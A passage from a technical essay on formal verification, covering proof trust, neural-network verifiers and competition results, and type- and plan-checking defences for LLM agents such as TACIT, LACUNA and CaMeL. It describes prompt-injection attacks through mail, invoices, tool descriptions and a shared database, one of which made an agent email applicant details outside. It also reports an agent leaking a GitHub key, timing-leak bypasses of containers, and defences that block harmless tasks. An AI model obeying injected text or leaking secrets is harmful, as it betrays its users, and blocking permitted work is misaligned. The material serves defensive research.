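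The operating system can undo almost any guarantee about a program, because it controls the program's memory and files. Proof checking can depend on it too: Comparator's sandbox relies on Linux, and its documentation describes an extra precaution against a weakness that Linux 7.1 will fix. seL4 and xv6 show that people can verify an operating system, but the invoice assistant runs on ordinary Linux.

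Finally, a proof about machine code relies on a written description of the processor, which can be wrong, as Kaashoek and Zeldovich found with RISC-V. Even if the description is correct, the chip may not match it. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads some memory cells so often that bits flip in neighbouring ones. No proof about software takes this into account. Repeating a proof check on a different machine protects against hardware errors in the check. Error-correcting memory helps protect the running application from random bit flips, but it doesn't stop every Rowhammer attack.

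For everyday software, wrong definitions and unproved outer code are probably the most likely causes of failure, followed by the runtime and libraries. Checker bugs have attracted more attention, but they are easier to guard against because running a second checker takes a few minutes.

### Questions to ask about "formally verified" software

A claim of verification can be weaker than it sounds. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for around 38 papers doesn't even state the main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. Xena recommends asking first whether the Lean statement matches the informal one, and then whether the code compiles. Adapted to software, and extended to the lower layers, the questions are:

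- **What does the theorem state?** Ask for the statement and its definitions, and try to restate them in plain words. For lean-zip, the answer is that data survives compression, which doesn't cover malicious archives.
- **Has anyone other than the producer checked the proof?** This can take serious equipment. Xena's author ran out of memory on Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and had to borrow a machine with 96 cores. Untrusted proofs belong in a sandbox, because processing them can run code.
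- **Which axioms does it use?** In Lean, anything beyond the three standard ones needs an explanation.
- **Which checkers accepted it, and which versions?** For a Lean proof from an untrusted source, look for Comparator with nanoda, both more recent than August 2026.
- **Is the theorem about the program that runs?** If it is about a model, ask what connects the two and how many tests they have passed.
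- **Which parts of the product have no theorem?** Look first at the code that reads files, talks to the network and calls the verified core.
- **What does the proof assume about the compiler, runtime, libraries, operating system and processor?** Compare the answer with the machine that will run the software.
- **Does the proof cover the current release?** A proof about last year's version may not apply to a program that has changed since.

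## What can be proved about a neural network

A proof about the invoice assistant's ordinary code doesn't cover the language model that reads the invoices. That model is a neural network, a long calculation whose constants, called weights or parameters, come from training. In some ways this makes it easier to reason about than most software, because it has no pointers, files or threads and consists mostly of additions and multiplications. Researchers have built tools that prove properties of neural networks, and nearly all of these properties have the same form:

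```
for every input x in a region X, the output f(x) is in a safe set S
```

One standard test problem is ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. A typical property is that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The region is a range of distances, angles and speeds, and the safe set contains every output except "clear of conflict".

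For networks that classify images, the usual property is local robustness, which means that small changes to a particular image don't change its class:

```
for every image x with |x_i − a_i| ≤ ε for every pixel value i:
  score_c(x) > score_j(x)  for every class j other than c
```

Here a is an image that the network puts in class c, and ε is the most that any pixel value may change. With ε = 1/255, each value can move up or down by one step on the usual brightness scale. People can't see such changes, but an attacker who knows the weights can sometimes find a combination of changes that alters the network's answer. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so the region can contain up to 3³⁰⁷² images, far too many to test.

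Local robustness covers only the neighbourhood of one image, so a tool has to prove it again for each new image. It also doesn't require c to be the right class, so a network that labels every image "cat" is robust for all of them.

### Bounding a small network by hand

A network consists of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum z through a simple function. The most common one in this field is ReLU, which returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Here is a network with two inputs and two neurons:

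```
y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2),  with x1 and x2 between −1 and 1
```

The simplest way to try to prove that y is at most 2.5 is interval arithmetic, which works out the range of each intermediate value. Both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. This bound is correct but too weak. For y to reach 4, x2 would have to be 1 in the first neuron and −1 in the second, and interval arithmetic doesn't account for both neurons using the same x2.

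Linear bounds do keep track of it. Between −2 and 2, the graph of ReLU never rises above the straight line from (−2, 0) to (2, 2), so ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 2)/2. Using this for both neurons gives:

```
y ≤ (x1 + x2 + 2)/2 + (x1 − x2 + 2)/2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3
```

Now x2 cancels out, and the bound drops from 4 to 3. Both methods are forms of bound propagation, which carries bounds through the network layer by layer. It is fast and never underestimates the range of outputs, so it can't prove a false property, but it can fail to prove a true one, as it does here. In a deep network, each layer starts from the overestimates of the one before, so the bounds tend to get looser.

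To get an exact answer, one can consider separately whether each neuron is active (z is at least 0) or inactive (z is at most 0). Within each case the network is linear, so its maximum is easy to find:

| x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 | y equals | Largest y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| active | active | 2·x1 | 2 |
| active | inactive | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| inactive | active | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| inactive | inactive | 0 | 0 |

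The true maximum is 2, so the property holds.

### Branch and bound

Every extra neuron can double the number of cases. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 neurons each, so there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Verifiers avoid checking most of them by using branch and bound. They first compute a bound that is quick to compute, and if it doesn't prove the property, they split a neuron into its two cases and try again in each.

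In the example, suppose the verifier splits the first neuron. If that neuron is inactive, y is ReLU(x1 − x2), and interval arithmetic shows that this is at most 2. The verifier doesn't need to split the second neuron in that case, so it checks three cases instead of four. In a large network, stopping early once can remove billions of cases. A verifier also never has to split a neuron whose bounds show that it is always active or always inactive in the region, and a network has many such neurons when the region is small.

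When a network has few inputs, splitting the input range often works better than splitting neurons. If x1 and x2 both lie between 0 and 1, the first neuron is always active and the second sum lies between −1 and 1, where ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2. Therefore y ≤ (3·x1 + x2 + 1)/2 ≤ 2.5. Bounding y on the other three quarters of the input square is no harder, so cutting the square into quarters proves the property without splitting a neuron. This method suits ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, but not networks that take images, which have thousands.

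No method of splitting is fast on every network. The SAT ReLU test problems encode Boolean satisfiability, a famously hard logic problem, as networks with a single hidden layer, so a verifier that was always fast would also solve satisfiability quickly. ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more neurons that need splitting. The difficulty of proving a property therefore depends on how the weights represent the function, as well as on the function itself.

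### The 2026 competition

Verifiers compete every year on shared problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 and reports their results from July 2026. The main track had 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool may answer that the property holds or supply an input that violates it. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and no answer scores 0. All tools ran on rented machines of equal cost.

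α,β-CROWN, developed mainly at the University of Illinois, won in both years. In 2026 it settled 3,164 instances, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck settled 92%, PyRAT 79% and NeuralSAT 78%. Nearly a third of the instances concern tiny sentence classifiers, all of which α,β-CROWN settled. Without them, its share is 91%. Its results on individual problem sets varied much more:

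| Networks | Parameters | Instances | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence classifiers | about 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Small image transformers (ViT) | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 62% |
| Road-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 80%, all counterexamples |
| Image classifiers for 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| VGG-16, an older image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

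The smallest networks in the competition had about 100 parameters. Size alone doesn't determine how hard a property is to check. For example, some of the VGG-16 properties let only one pixel change, which probably leaves few neurons to split. The tools have also improved. When researchers first tried the ACAS Xu properties, some took days and some never finished, but three tools can now settle each of the 186 within two minutes.

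Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, though this usually lowers their accuracy. One such network sorts images into ten classes. When its developers trained it for changes of up to 2/255, it classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved 66.0% both correct and robust. For changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

A team at Stony Brook University had Claude Code write the most surprising entry, Vibecheck, over two months, mostly with Claude Opus 4.8. Vibecheck finished close behind a tool that many researchers had developed over years, and the organisers found no wrong answers in its results. However, nobody has proved Vibecheck itself correct, so the evidence that it is correct comes only from testing.

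### Wrong answers

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong. Agate had 955, at least partly because a late bug spoiled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58, and α,β-CROWN one. These counts combine false claims with missing or invalid counterexamples, so they don't show how often a tool "proved" something false.

The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it. They can't check a "holds" answer this way, so they accept it unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. A tool called ACT reported that all 200 of the ViT properties hold, while α,β-CROWN proved only 123. The proposers of these problems had removed any instances for which they found a counterexample, so a program that answered "holds" every time without analysing the network might have scored just as well as ACT. ACT may be right about all 200, but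 this result deserves suspicion because the tool gave 10 wrong answers elsewhere and settled only a quarter of the instances for the 100-class image networks.

Two problem sets test the verifiers themselves. SAT ReLU's author knows the answers in advance, and SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that common search methods are unlikely to find. α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer, on SoundnessBench. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, gave 14 wrong answers, all on SAT ReLU.

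The organisers also changed how they treat tiny violations. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance on every condition, including the limits of the region. In the example above, the property y ≤ 2 is true. But with a tolerance of 0.0001, a tool could submit x1 = 1.0001 and x2 = 0, which gives y = 2.0002, and the organisers would have had to accept both this counterexample and another tool's correct proof.

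Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to lie exactly within the region. If the organisers run the network on that input and the output fully violates the property, the counterexample refutes any tool that answered "holds". If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but its answer doesn't count against other tools. Two contradictory answers can therefore both earn points. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, because the organisers' run of the network also contains rounding errors.

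### Real numbers and machine numbers

Most verifiers reason about real numbers, but computers run networks with floating-point numbers. A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven decimal digits, and the computer rounds every result to fit. Suppose a neuron adds 1, 16,777,216 and −16,777,216. The exact sum is 1. If the computer adds the numbers from left to right, the first step should give 16,777,217, but the 32-bit format can't represent that number, so the computer rounds it to 16,777,216 and the final sum is 0. If it adds the two large numbers first, it gets 1. A proof that this neuron's output is always at least 0.5 would be valid for real numbers but wrong for a program that adds from left to right.

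Real networks seldom contain numbers this far apart, and most rounding errors are tiny. But an attacker can look for inputs where a tiny error matters. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) cites 2020 work by Jia and Rinard that used rounding errors to disprove robustness claims about verified networks.

A verifier can allow for rounding by always rounding the lower end of an interval down and the upper end up. PyRAT's developers say the tool accounts for floating-point errors when it runs on an ordinary processor. Graphics processors, which run most large networks, make this harder because they may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which can change the rounding error.

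TorchLean addresses the problem inside Lean. A developer defines a network once, and Lean can then interpret that definition using real numbers for proofs, intervals for bounds, or 32-bit numbers for execution. Lean's proof checker can't analyze the language's built-in floating-point numbers, so George and colleagues wrote their own bit-level model of 32-bit arithmetic. They proved that its basic operations return the exact result, correctly rounded, as long as nothing overflows.

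Using a single definition also avoids a common source of mistakes. Verifiers usually work on an exported copy of a network, and if the export treats the edges of an image differently from the original, the proof applies only to the copy and not to the network in use.

The exact model of arithmetic is very slow. In one experiment with a neural controller, a refinement step that took 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python took about 1,212 seconds with the exact model. TorchLean can also run networks on graphics processors, but that code has not been proved correct, so any claim about such a run has to assume that the code agrees with the model.

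### Certificates for "holds" answers

A verifier could supply a proof with each "holds" answer so that the answer can be checked. For y ≤ 2.5, the proof would list the three cases from the branch-and-bound search, with a short calculation for each. For example, when both neurons are active, y equals 2·x1, which is at most 2 because x1 ≤ 1. As in proof-carrying code, the producer does the search, and the checker only has to confirm that the cases cover the whole region and repeat the arithmetic.

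Several groups have published methods for producing such proofs, and the competition's organisers hope to require them eventually. A proof would settle whether ACT's results on the 200 transformer properties are correct. A proof about real numbers removes the need to trust the verifier but does not solve the rounding problem.

TorchLean can check certificates from α,β-CROWN, an outside tool. The tool supplies bounds for each neuron and the slopes of the lines it used, and a Lean program recomputes each step. George and colleagues tried several methods on 30 properties of networks that recognise handwritten digits. Interval arithmetic in Lean proved none, and linear bounds in Lean proved six. An outside tool from the same family as α,β-CROWN reported 13 as proved, but Lean had not checked those. Even the six depend on Lean's built-in floating-point numbers, which the checking program used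 for speed. TorchLean contains the parts of a complete guarantee, but these results don't yet combine them.

They did better on a much simpler classifier that has no hidden neurons and so needs no splitting. It correctly classified 349 of 360 digit images, and the checker confirmed robustness for 318, taking about 0.03 milliseconds each.

### From image classifiers to language models

A language model is a transformer, like the networks in the ViT problems. The ViT networks have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and their designers had already simplified them to make verification feasible. Qwen2.5 32B, a language model of moderate size, has about 400,000 times as many parameters as the largest of these.

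The calculations are also harder to bound. ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so it can be handled exactly by splitting it into two cases. A transformer's attention step multiplies computed values by one another and uses exponentials, so a small number of cases can't capture it exactly. A language model also runs once for each token of its answer, adding that token to its input before choosing the next. If the bounds leave just two possible tokens at each step, there are about a million possible texts after 20 tokens.

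The competition's sentence classifiers, from a problem set called safeNLP, avoid most of this. One recognises when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human, and the other deals with medical questions. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the verified network is a small classifier that works on this list. To define a region, the researchers took a sentence, generated variations with the same meaning, and drew the smallest box that contains all their lists. The property to be proved is that the classifier gives every point in the box the correct label.

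Of the 1,080 properties, 418 hold and 662 are violated. Neither result proves much about sentences, because a violation may be at a point in the box that doesn't correspond to any sentence, and a new paraphrase of the original may lie outside the box. The proof also does not cover the large model that turns sentences into numbers, where most of the understanding happens.

### Proofs from understanding a network

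Bound propagation uses little knowledge of what a network has learned. If researchers understood how a network works, they might be able to write a much shorter proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a network's weights, which algorithm it has learned.

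Researchers trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with about 8,300 parameters, to return the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. All learned much the same algorithm. The attention step gives each number a weight that grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and the network then copies whatever has the most weight. This method can be less reliable when several numbers are close to the largest. For 63, 62, 62, 62, the three smaller numbers together get 87% as much weight as the 63.

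There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs. One proof considers only inputs with at most three different numbers, namely the largest, the last and one other. Attention takes a weighted average, so if no single smaller number can lead the network to a wrong answer, a mixture of them can't either. Other proofs use more of the explanation and need fewer steps:

| Proof | Accuracy it guarantees, on average | Arithmetic operations |
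| --- | --- | --- |
| Run the network on every input | 99.9% | about 140 trillion |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | about 34 million |
| Use more of the explanation | 70.2% | about 2 million |
| Also replace parts of the network with cheap approximations | 28.3% | about 2 million |

Understanding the network therefore cut the work by a factor of about four million, while the guaranteed accuracy fell by less than five percentage points. Unlike a proof of robustness, a proof of accuracy gives the share of all inputs that the network gets right, but doesn't guarantee the answer for any particular one.

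The shorter proofs are weaker because the explanation is only approximately true. Each table of weights consists of a clear pattern plus a small remainder that looks like noise. A proof has to cover the case where the remainders combine in the worst possible way, although in practice they mostly cancel out. When Gross and colleagues approximated several tables separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the noise cancels. If so, proofs about deeper networks will be much harder, since errors can build up in every layer. They suggest arguing about typical errors instead of worst-case ones, but this would give up the certainty of a proof.

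Later work extended the method to other small networks. The transformers that find the largest number have only an attention step, while most transformers also have layers of neurons. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons that adds numbers on a clock with 59 hours. They found that the neurons approximate the area under a curve, each contributing one thin rectangle. Mathematicians have long known how to bound the error of such approximations, so the researchers could bound the layer's error from its weights, without running it on all 3,481 pairs.

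In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their proof, based on an explanation of how the networks work, took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds to try all 14,400 inputs. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, but 0% for about half. Many of the networks for which the proof failed don't quite follow the explanation. Proofs based on an earlier explanation of the same kind of network guaranteed 0% every time.

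That makes compact proofs a good way to test whether researchers understand a network, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends them for this. They are still at a very early stage as a way to verify useful networks. In all three studies, a computer could have tried every input, with much less human effort than the explanations took.

### What counts as a correct answer

Scale may turn out to be a temporary obstacle, but even a verifier that could decide any property of any language model in a second would need a precise statement of that property. To prove that the model returns the amount due for every invoice, the assistant's owner would need a definition of "the amount due" for every possible PDF file, including scans, credit notes and invoices with a discount for early payment. A complete definition would itself be a program that reads invoices correctly, so anyone who had one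 wouldn't need the model.

The tasks in the compact proofs avoid this problem because "the largest of four numbers" has an exact definition. Gross and colleagues point out that their method works for any measure of performance that has a formal specification. For ordinary programs, the difference between what people intend and what the specification says is often small enough for a person to inspect. Nobody knows how to write a specification for a model that summarises a contract or answers a customer's complaint, and two careful people may disagree about which of two outputs is better.

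Robustness only compares the model's answers with each other, but somebody still has to decide which changes to the input should make no difference. A rule that changing a few pixels must never change the amount would be wrong, because a decimal point is only a few pixels. A rule that the small print must never affect the payee is closer to what the owner wants, and the competition's new format for properties can express comparisons between two runs of the same network. But small print sometimes contains a legitimate change of bank details, and whether a sentence is legitimate depends on what it means and who wrote it.

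Some useful properties of the model's output are easy to state, such as that the amount is a positive number, appears on the page, and is no more than 5,000 euros. A perfect verifier could prove these for every invoice. But a few lines of ordinary code can check them each time the model produces an answer, and that code keeps working when the provider replaces the model.

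## Using types to limit what a model can do

Ordinary code handles every action request from a language model, so developers can prove things about the model's actions without proving anything about the model itself. For example, they can prove that no action deletes a file or sends a bank password to a stranger, even though nobody can prove that the model reads every invoice correctly.

AI Engineer's *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (2026), a write-up of a talk by the programming-language designer Erik Meijer, gives two reasons for this change of target. First, "safe text" has no mathematical definition, whereas "this plan deletes no files" is easy to define. Second, checking the final answer is too late, because an agent usually calls its tools one at a time and answers at the end. It can empty an account before it returns a harmless-looking answer.

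Meijer has the model write its plan as a short program, which a checker examines before anything runs. In the write-up's Lean example, a plan can read a file, delete a file or finish with an answer. The rules for proving a plan free of deletions cover only reading and finishing, so no proof exists for a plan that deletes something. A plan that reads a file and reports its length has a proof, which must cover any text the file might contain. The program that carries out plans accepts only those with a valid proof. This is proof-carrying code with the model as producer, and the guarantee is just as narrow as it was in 1996. It doesn't cover whether the plan reads the right file, and it fails if the program that carries out the plan deletes files on its own.

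### Checking a plan against business rules

Meijer (2026), in *Return of the Theorem*, applies the idea to a car dealer's chatbot that a customer talked into selling a car for $1. The dealer first writes the business rules in logic, including a lowest price for each car and a ban on selling below it. The model then writes its plan in the same logic. An SMT solver searches for a sale that the plan would agree to and the rules forbid:

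```
find a customer, a car and a price such that
  the plan sells the car to the customer at that price
  and price < lowest_price(car)
```

If the plan accepts whatever the customer offers, the solver finds a possible sale at $1, below the lowest allowed price, and the system discards the plan and has the model generate another. A proof from the solver that no such sale exists guarantees that every sale the plan could make is at or above the lowest allowed price.

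Rules can also restrict where information goes. An email might instruct an assistant to send a summary of the whole mailbox to an outside address. If the model writes its plan before it sees any mail, this instruction arrives too late to add a step. But a tool's description can contain a similar instruction, and the model reads those descriptions while planning. Meijer's *Guardians of the Agents* therefore adds a rule that text from fetched mail must never reach the body of a message to an address outside the company. The checker looks for a path through the plan from the fetched mail to the body of such a message.

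A plan can pass such checks and still do damage. In one of Meijer's examples, a user asks an agent to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`, and the model's plan deletes every file ending in `.txt`. If the specification requires only that the two files be gone, the plan satisfies it. To rule out this plan, the specification must also require that all other files remain.

### Capabilities in types

A type system can enforce some of these rules without a separate rule book. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, built TACIT, a system in which an agent acts by writing short programs in Scala 3. Access to files, the network and other resources requires a capability, and Scala records in a function's type which capabilities the function may use:

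```scala
String -> Unit          // uses no capabilities
String ->{file} Unit    // may use the capability `file`
```

A function of the first kind is pure, which means it can only compute a result from its input. It can't write to a file, print anything or contact a server.

TACIT keeps secret data in a container called `Classified`, which the agent's program can't open. The program can only pass a function to the container's `map` method, which applies the function to the contents and puts the result in a new container. `map` accepts only pure functions, so the function can't leak the contents while it runs.

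Suppose the owner of the invoice assistant asks for the payment terms in a confidential contract. TACIT accepts this program:

```scala
val terms = requestFileSystem("/office") {
  val contract = readClassified("/office/private/acme.txt")
  chat("List the payment terms.", contract)
}
println(terms)
```

The first line gives the program access to one folder until the closing brace. `readClassified` returns the contract in a container, and `chat` sends it to a second language model that the owner trusts with secrets, such as one on the owner's computer. The answer also comes back in a container. `println` then shows the payment terms on the owner's screen but shows the agent only `Classified(****)`, so the main model can organise the work without seeing the contract, even if it runs on another company's servers.

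TACIT rejects the next program:

```scala
requestFileSystem("/office") {
  val key = readClassified("/office/private/bank-key.txt")
  key.map { k => println(k) }
}
```

Printing requires a capability, so the function inside `map` has the type `String ->{io} Unit`, but `map` requires `String -> Unit`. The compiler reports the mismatch, and none of the program runs. Odersky and colleagues found an agent doing the same thing with a GitHub key in their benchmark runs. The compiler also stops a program from saving access for later. If the program returns a function that would open a file after the closing brace, the compiler rejects the program because the function's type mentions the expired capability.

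The agent could otherwise bypass these guarantees using features that most languages provide, so TACIT compiles the agent's programs in a restricted "safe mode" that forbids unchecked casts, reflection (looking up parts of a program by name while it runs) and any library code that isn't marked as safe. Error messages could also reveal a secret, so the runtime catches errors and turns them into ordinary values that a container can hold.

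TACIT's threat model assumes that the main model, every program it writes, and every file or web page it reads may be fully malicious. The trusted base consists of the Scala compiler, TACIT's library, the runtime and the second model. The types don't block every leak. For instance, a function inside `map` could run longer if the first bit of the key is 1, and an agent that timed it would learn that bit.

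### How well TACIT worked

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a software project with a folder of secrets. They combined 12 ordinary tasks with 10 attacks hidden in the project's files, such as a fake error message that asks for a password. Another 11 requests asked for the secrets directly or under a pretext. They ran everything twice, once with the secrets in containers and once with the secrets as plain text:

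| Model | Secrets | Leaks in 120 hidden attacks | Leaks in 11 malicious requests | Ordinary tasks completed under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | in containers | 0 | 0 | 99.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | plain text | 0 | 2 | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | in containers | 0 | 0 | 90.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | plain text | 3 | 8 | 88.3% |

No data leaked with containers, but this follows from the design, so the experiment mainly tests whether the implementation is sound. The completion rates are more informative because they show that agents can do useful work on data they can't see. Sonnet did worse with plain text partly because it sometimes stopped to warn the user about an attack or ran out of time.

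The types did little to hinder ordinary work. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, three models solved 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points more tasks when they wrote Scala than when they called tools in the usual way, and at most 8% of the programs needed another attempt because of errors. On 300 software repairs, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it.

The researchers also adapted AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark that hides attacks in the emails, files and web pages an agent reads. Only one of 1,926 attacks on two models counted as a success. In that case, the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review that recommended the attacker's. The purity rule probably had little to do with this result. The agents' instructions for this test cover side effects inside functions passed to `map`, which suggests that the adapted tools didn't require capabilities.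 The attacks more likely failed because the hostile text was in containers and the main model never read it.

### Filling typed gaps while a program runs

In TACIT, a conventional agent submits one program after another. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, put the model inside the program. A developer leaves a gap with a type and a description:

```scala
val due: Int = agent("the amount due on this invoice, in euros")
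```

When the program reaches this line, the model writes code to fill the gap. The code can use any variable or function available at that point, and it can contain further gaps. Before the code runs, the compiler checks that it produces an `Int`. If the check fails, the model gets the error messages and tries again.

LACUNA accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. In one example, the model's code subtracts 50 from an account balance of 100 and then returns text where the program needs a number. An ordinary Python program would change the balance before anyone noticed the mistake. LACUNA rejects the code before it runs, so the balance stays at 100. This protects only against mistakes the compiler can detect. Code that passes the check can still stop halfway if, say, the connection to the bank fails.

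If the developer turns on capability tracking in LACUNA, the code in a gap can use only the capabilities available there. LACUNA can also use TACIT's containers. A trusted local model can then write code inside `map` with access to the secret data, whereas in TACIT the main model has to write that function without access to the data.

LACUNA's benchmark results are weaker than TACIT's. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions about a fixed collection of documents, DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 27.1% correctly, and the compiler rejected 8.6% of its code. The paper gives no score for an ordinary agent with the same model and search tool, so this shows only that the design works. On τ²-bench, the same model solved 76.0% of 392 tasks with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. That 14-point gap is substantial, though Zhao and colleagues call the results "on par". Types alone probably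 don't explain it, since TACIT scored no lower than ordinary tool calls on two of the same domains, though with different models. LACUNA also turns each user message into a new gap, which may work poorly in conversations.

Weaker models have more trouble writing code that the compiler accepts. On the telecom tasks, the compiler rejected 89% of the code that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote. The rejected code could do no harm, but the agent made little progress.

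Zhao and colleagues also ran AgentDojo's attacks, and 8 of 1,898 succeeded. They point out that an attacker can still steer the model into misusing a capability that its task requires. For example, an agent that has to send messages can send the wrong one.

Zhao and colleagues write, "Well-typed is not correct." Code with the right type may use the wrong method, call the wrong tool or return a plausible but wrong value. In the example above, the model could fill the gap with the invoice number, which is also an `Int`. Zhao and colleagues suggest adding refinement types, which could require the amount to be positive and within the daily limit. That would exclude some wrong numbers, but 800 would still pass when the invoice is for 900.

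### Keeping instructions apart from data

TACIT and LACUNA restrict what a program may do, but not which data may influence a permitted action. If the assistant may pay any approved supplier, text in the small print of an invoice might cause it to pay the wrong supplier. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, addresses this by tracking where each value came from.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts values from it. An interpreter runs the plan and labels every value with its sources and with who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy examines the labels and allows or refuses the call. In simplified form, a plan for the assistant might be:

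```python
text   = read_invoice("march.pdf")
payee  = extract("the payee's account", text)   # source: invoice
amount = extract("the amount due", text)        # source: invoice
send_money(payee, amount)
```

The invoice can't add a fifth line to the plan, because the first model finished the plan without reading the invoice. But the invoice can still supply a false account number. A strict policy would require the payee to come from the user, so the interpreter would refuse to run the last line. It would also refuse every legitimate invoice, since part of an invoice's purpose is to tell the business whom to pay. The owner would have to relax the policy to accept a payee from an invoice if the account is on the approved list. The label would then add little protection beyond what the list provides.

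Such refusals are common in tests. Nikolaou and colleagues ran 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 under CaMeL and their extension of it, CaMeLoT. Both systems blocked 17, including 6 of the 16 banking tasks.

CaMeLoT checks the plan before any tool runs. It turns the plan into a finite set of states, and a model checker looks for a path through them that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the model uses that path to repair the plan. This works for 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies on these tasks. Most of the others depend on facts known only during the run, such as who can currently open a shared file, so CaMeL still checks them then.

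Looking at the whole plan also allows rules about order and completion. In one of Nikolaou and colleagues' examples, an agent that opens a security ticket must later resolve it or pass it on. For the assistant, a similar rule could require every plan to end by paying the invoice or asking the owner about it. The method has to simplify loops, so it sometimes rejects a plan that would have been safe.

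CaMeL's separation can fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each using CaMeL. One read job applications from a database, one coordinated the work and one sent messages. The coordinator included a summary of the applications in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted instructions from its user. An instruction hidden in the database therefore reached the messaging agent's planning model, which emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

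Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents one channel for instructions and another for data, with an interpreter that keeps tool results out of the instructions. Across five models on a version of AgentDojo with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the fix. The attacks were set in advance, and the researchers warn that attackers who adapt to their target do better. They also ran CaMeL without any policies on data, so their results cover only which actions the agents choose, not the account numbers and amounts used in those actions.

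CaMeL also lowered the success rate on ordinary work. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, it fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The fix lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. Better models seem to be better at planning without seeing the data, so the loss may continue to shrink.

Comparisons between CaMeL and TACIT on AgentDojo are inconclusive. Each let through one of 1,926 attacks. With o4-mini, CaMeL completed 81.4% of the office tasks and TACIT 52.9%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL completed 1.4% of the travel tasks and TACIT 64.3%. Odersky and colleagues describe the two systems' success rates as comparable, but these differences are large and don't consistently favor either system.

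### Permitted and correct actions

The four approaches guarantee different things:

| Approach | Which actions the model can cause | Where information can go | What form results take |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan checked by a solver | Those the written rules allow | Restricted if a rule covers it | Restricted if a rule covers it |
| TACIT | Those its capabilities allow | Secrets stay in containers, apart from timing leaks and outside programs | Tool inputs and results have declared types |
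| LACUNA | Those the capabilities at the gap allow, if tracking is on | As in TACIT, if the program uses containers | The result has the gap's type |
| CaMeL | Those in a plan made from the user's request | Policies can refuse a call because of a value's source or readers | The second model's answers fit a stated format |

None of these guarantees makes an action correct. For 22 of the 97 tasks in Nikolaou and colleagues' test, both systems permitted a plan that didn't do what the user had asked. That is more tasks than they both blocked. The checks can't reduce these failures, but the researchers expect stronger planning models to do so.

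Permitted channels can also carry harmful content. The attacker's hotel recommendation reached the user through a review that the agent was allowed to quote. A supplier's contract could contain the sentence "Our bank details have changed; please update them today". TACIT would keep this sentence from the main model but might show it to the owner as part of the payment terms. If the owner then updates the approved list with the new bank details, every later payment to the fraudster will comply with the rules.

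Even so, these systems greatly reduce what an attacker can gain. Without them, a hidden instruction might make the assistant do anything its tools allow. If the assistant has a narrow set of capabilities and is limited to a list of approved suppliers, the attacker has to become an approved supplier, imitate one or deceive the owner. These are ordinary kinds of fraud, and businesses already have some defences against them.

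### What the restrictions cost

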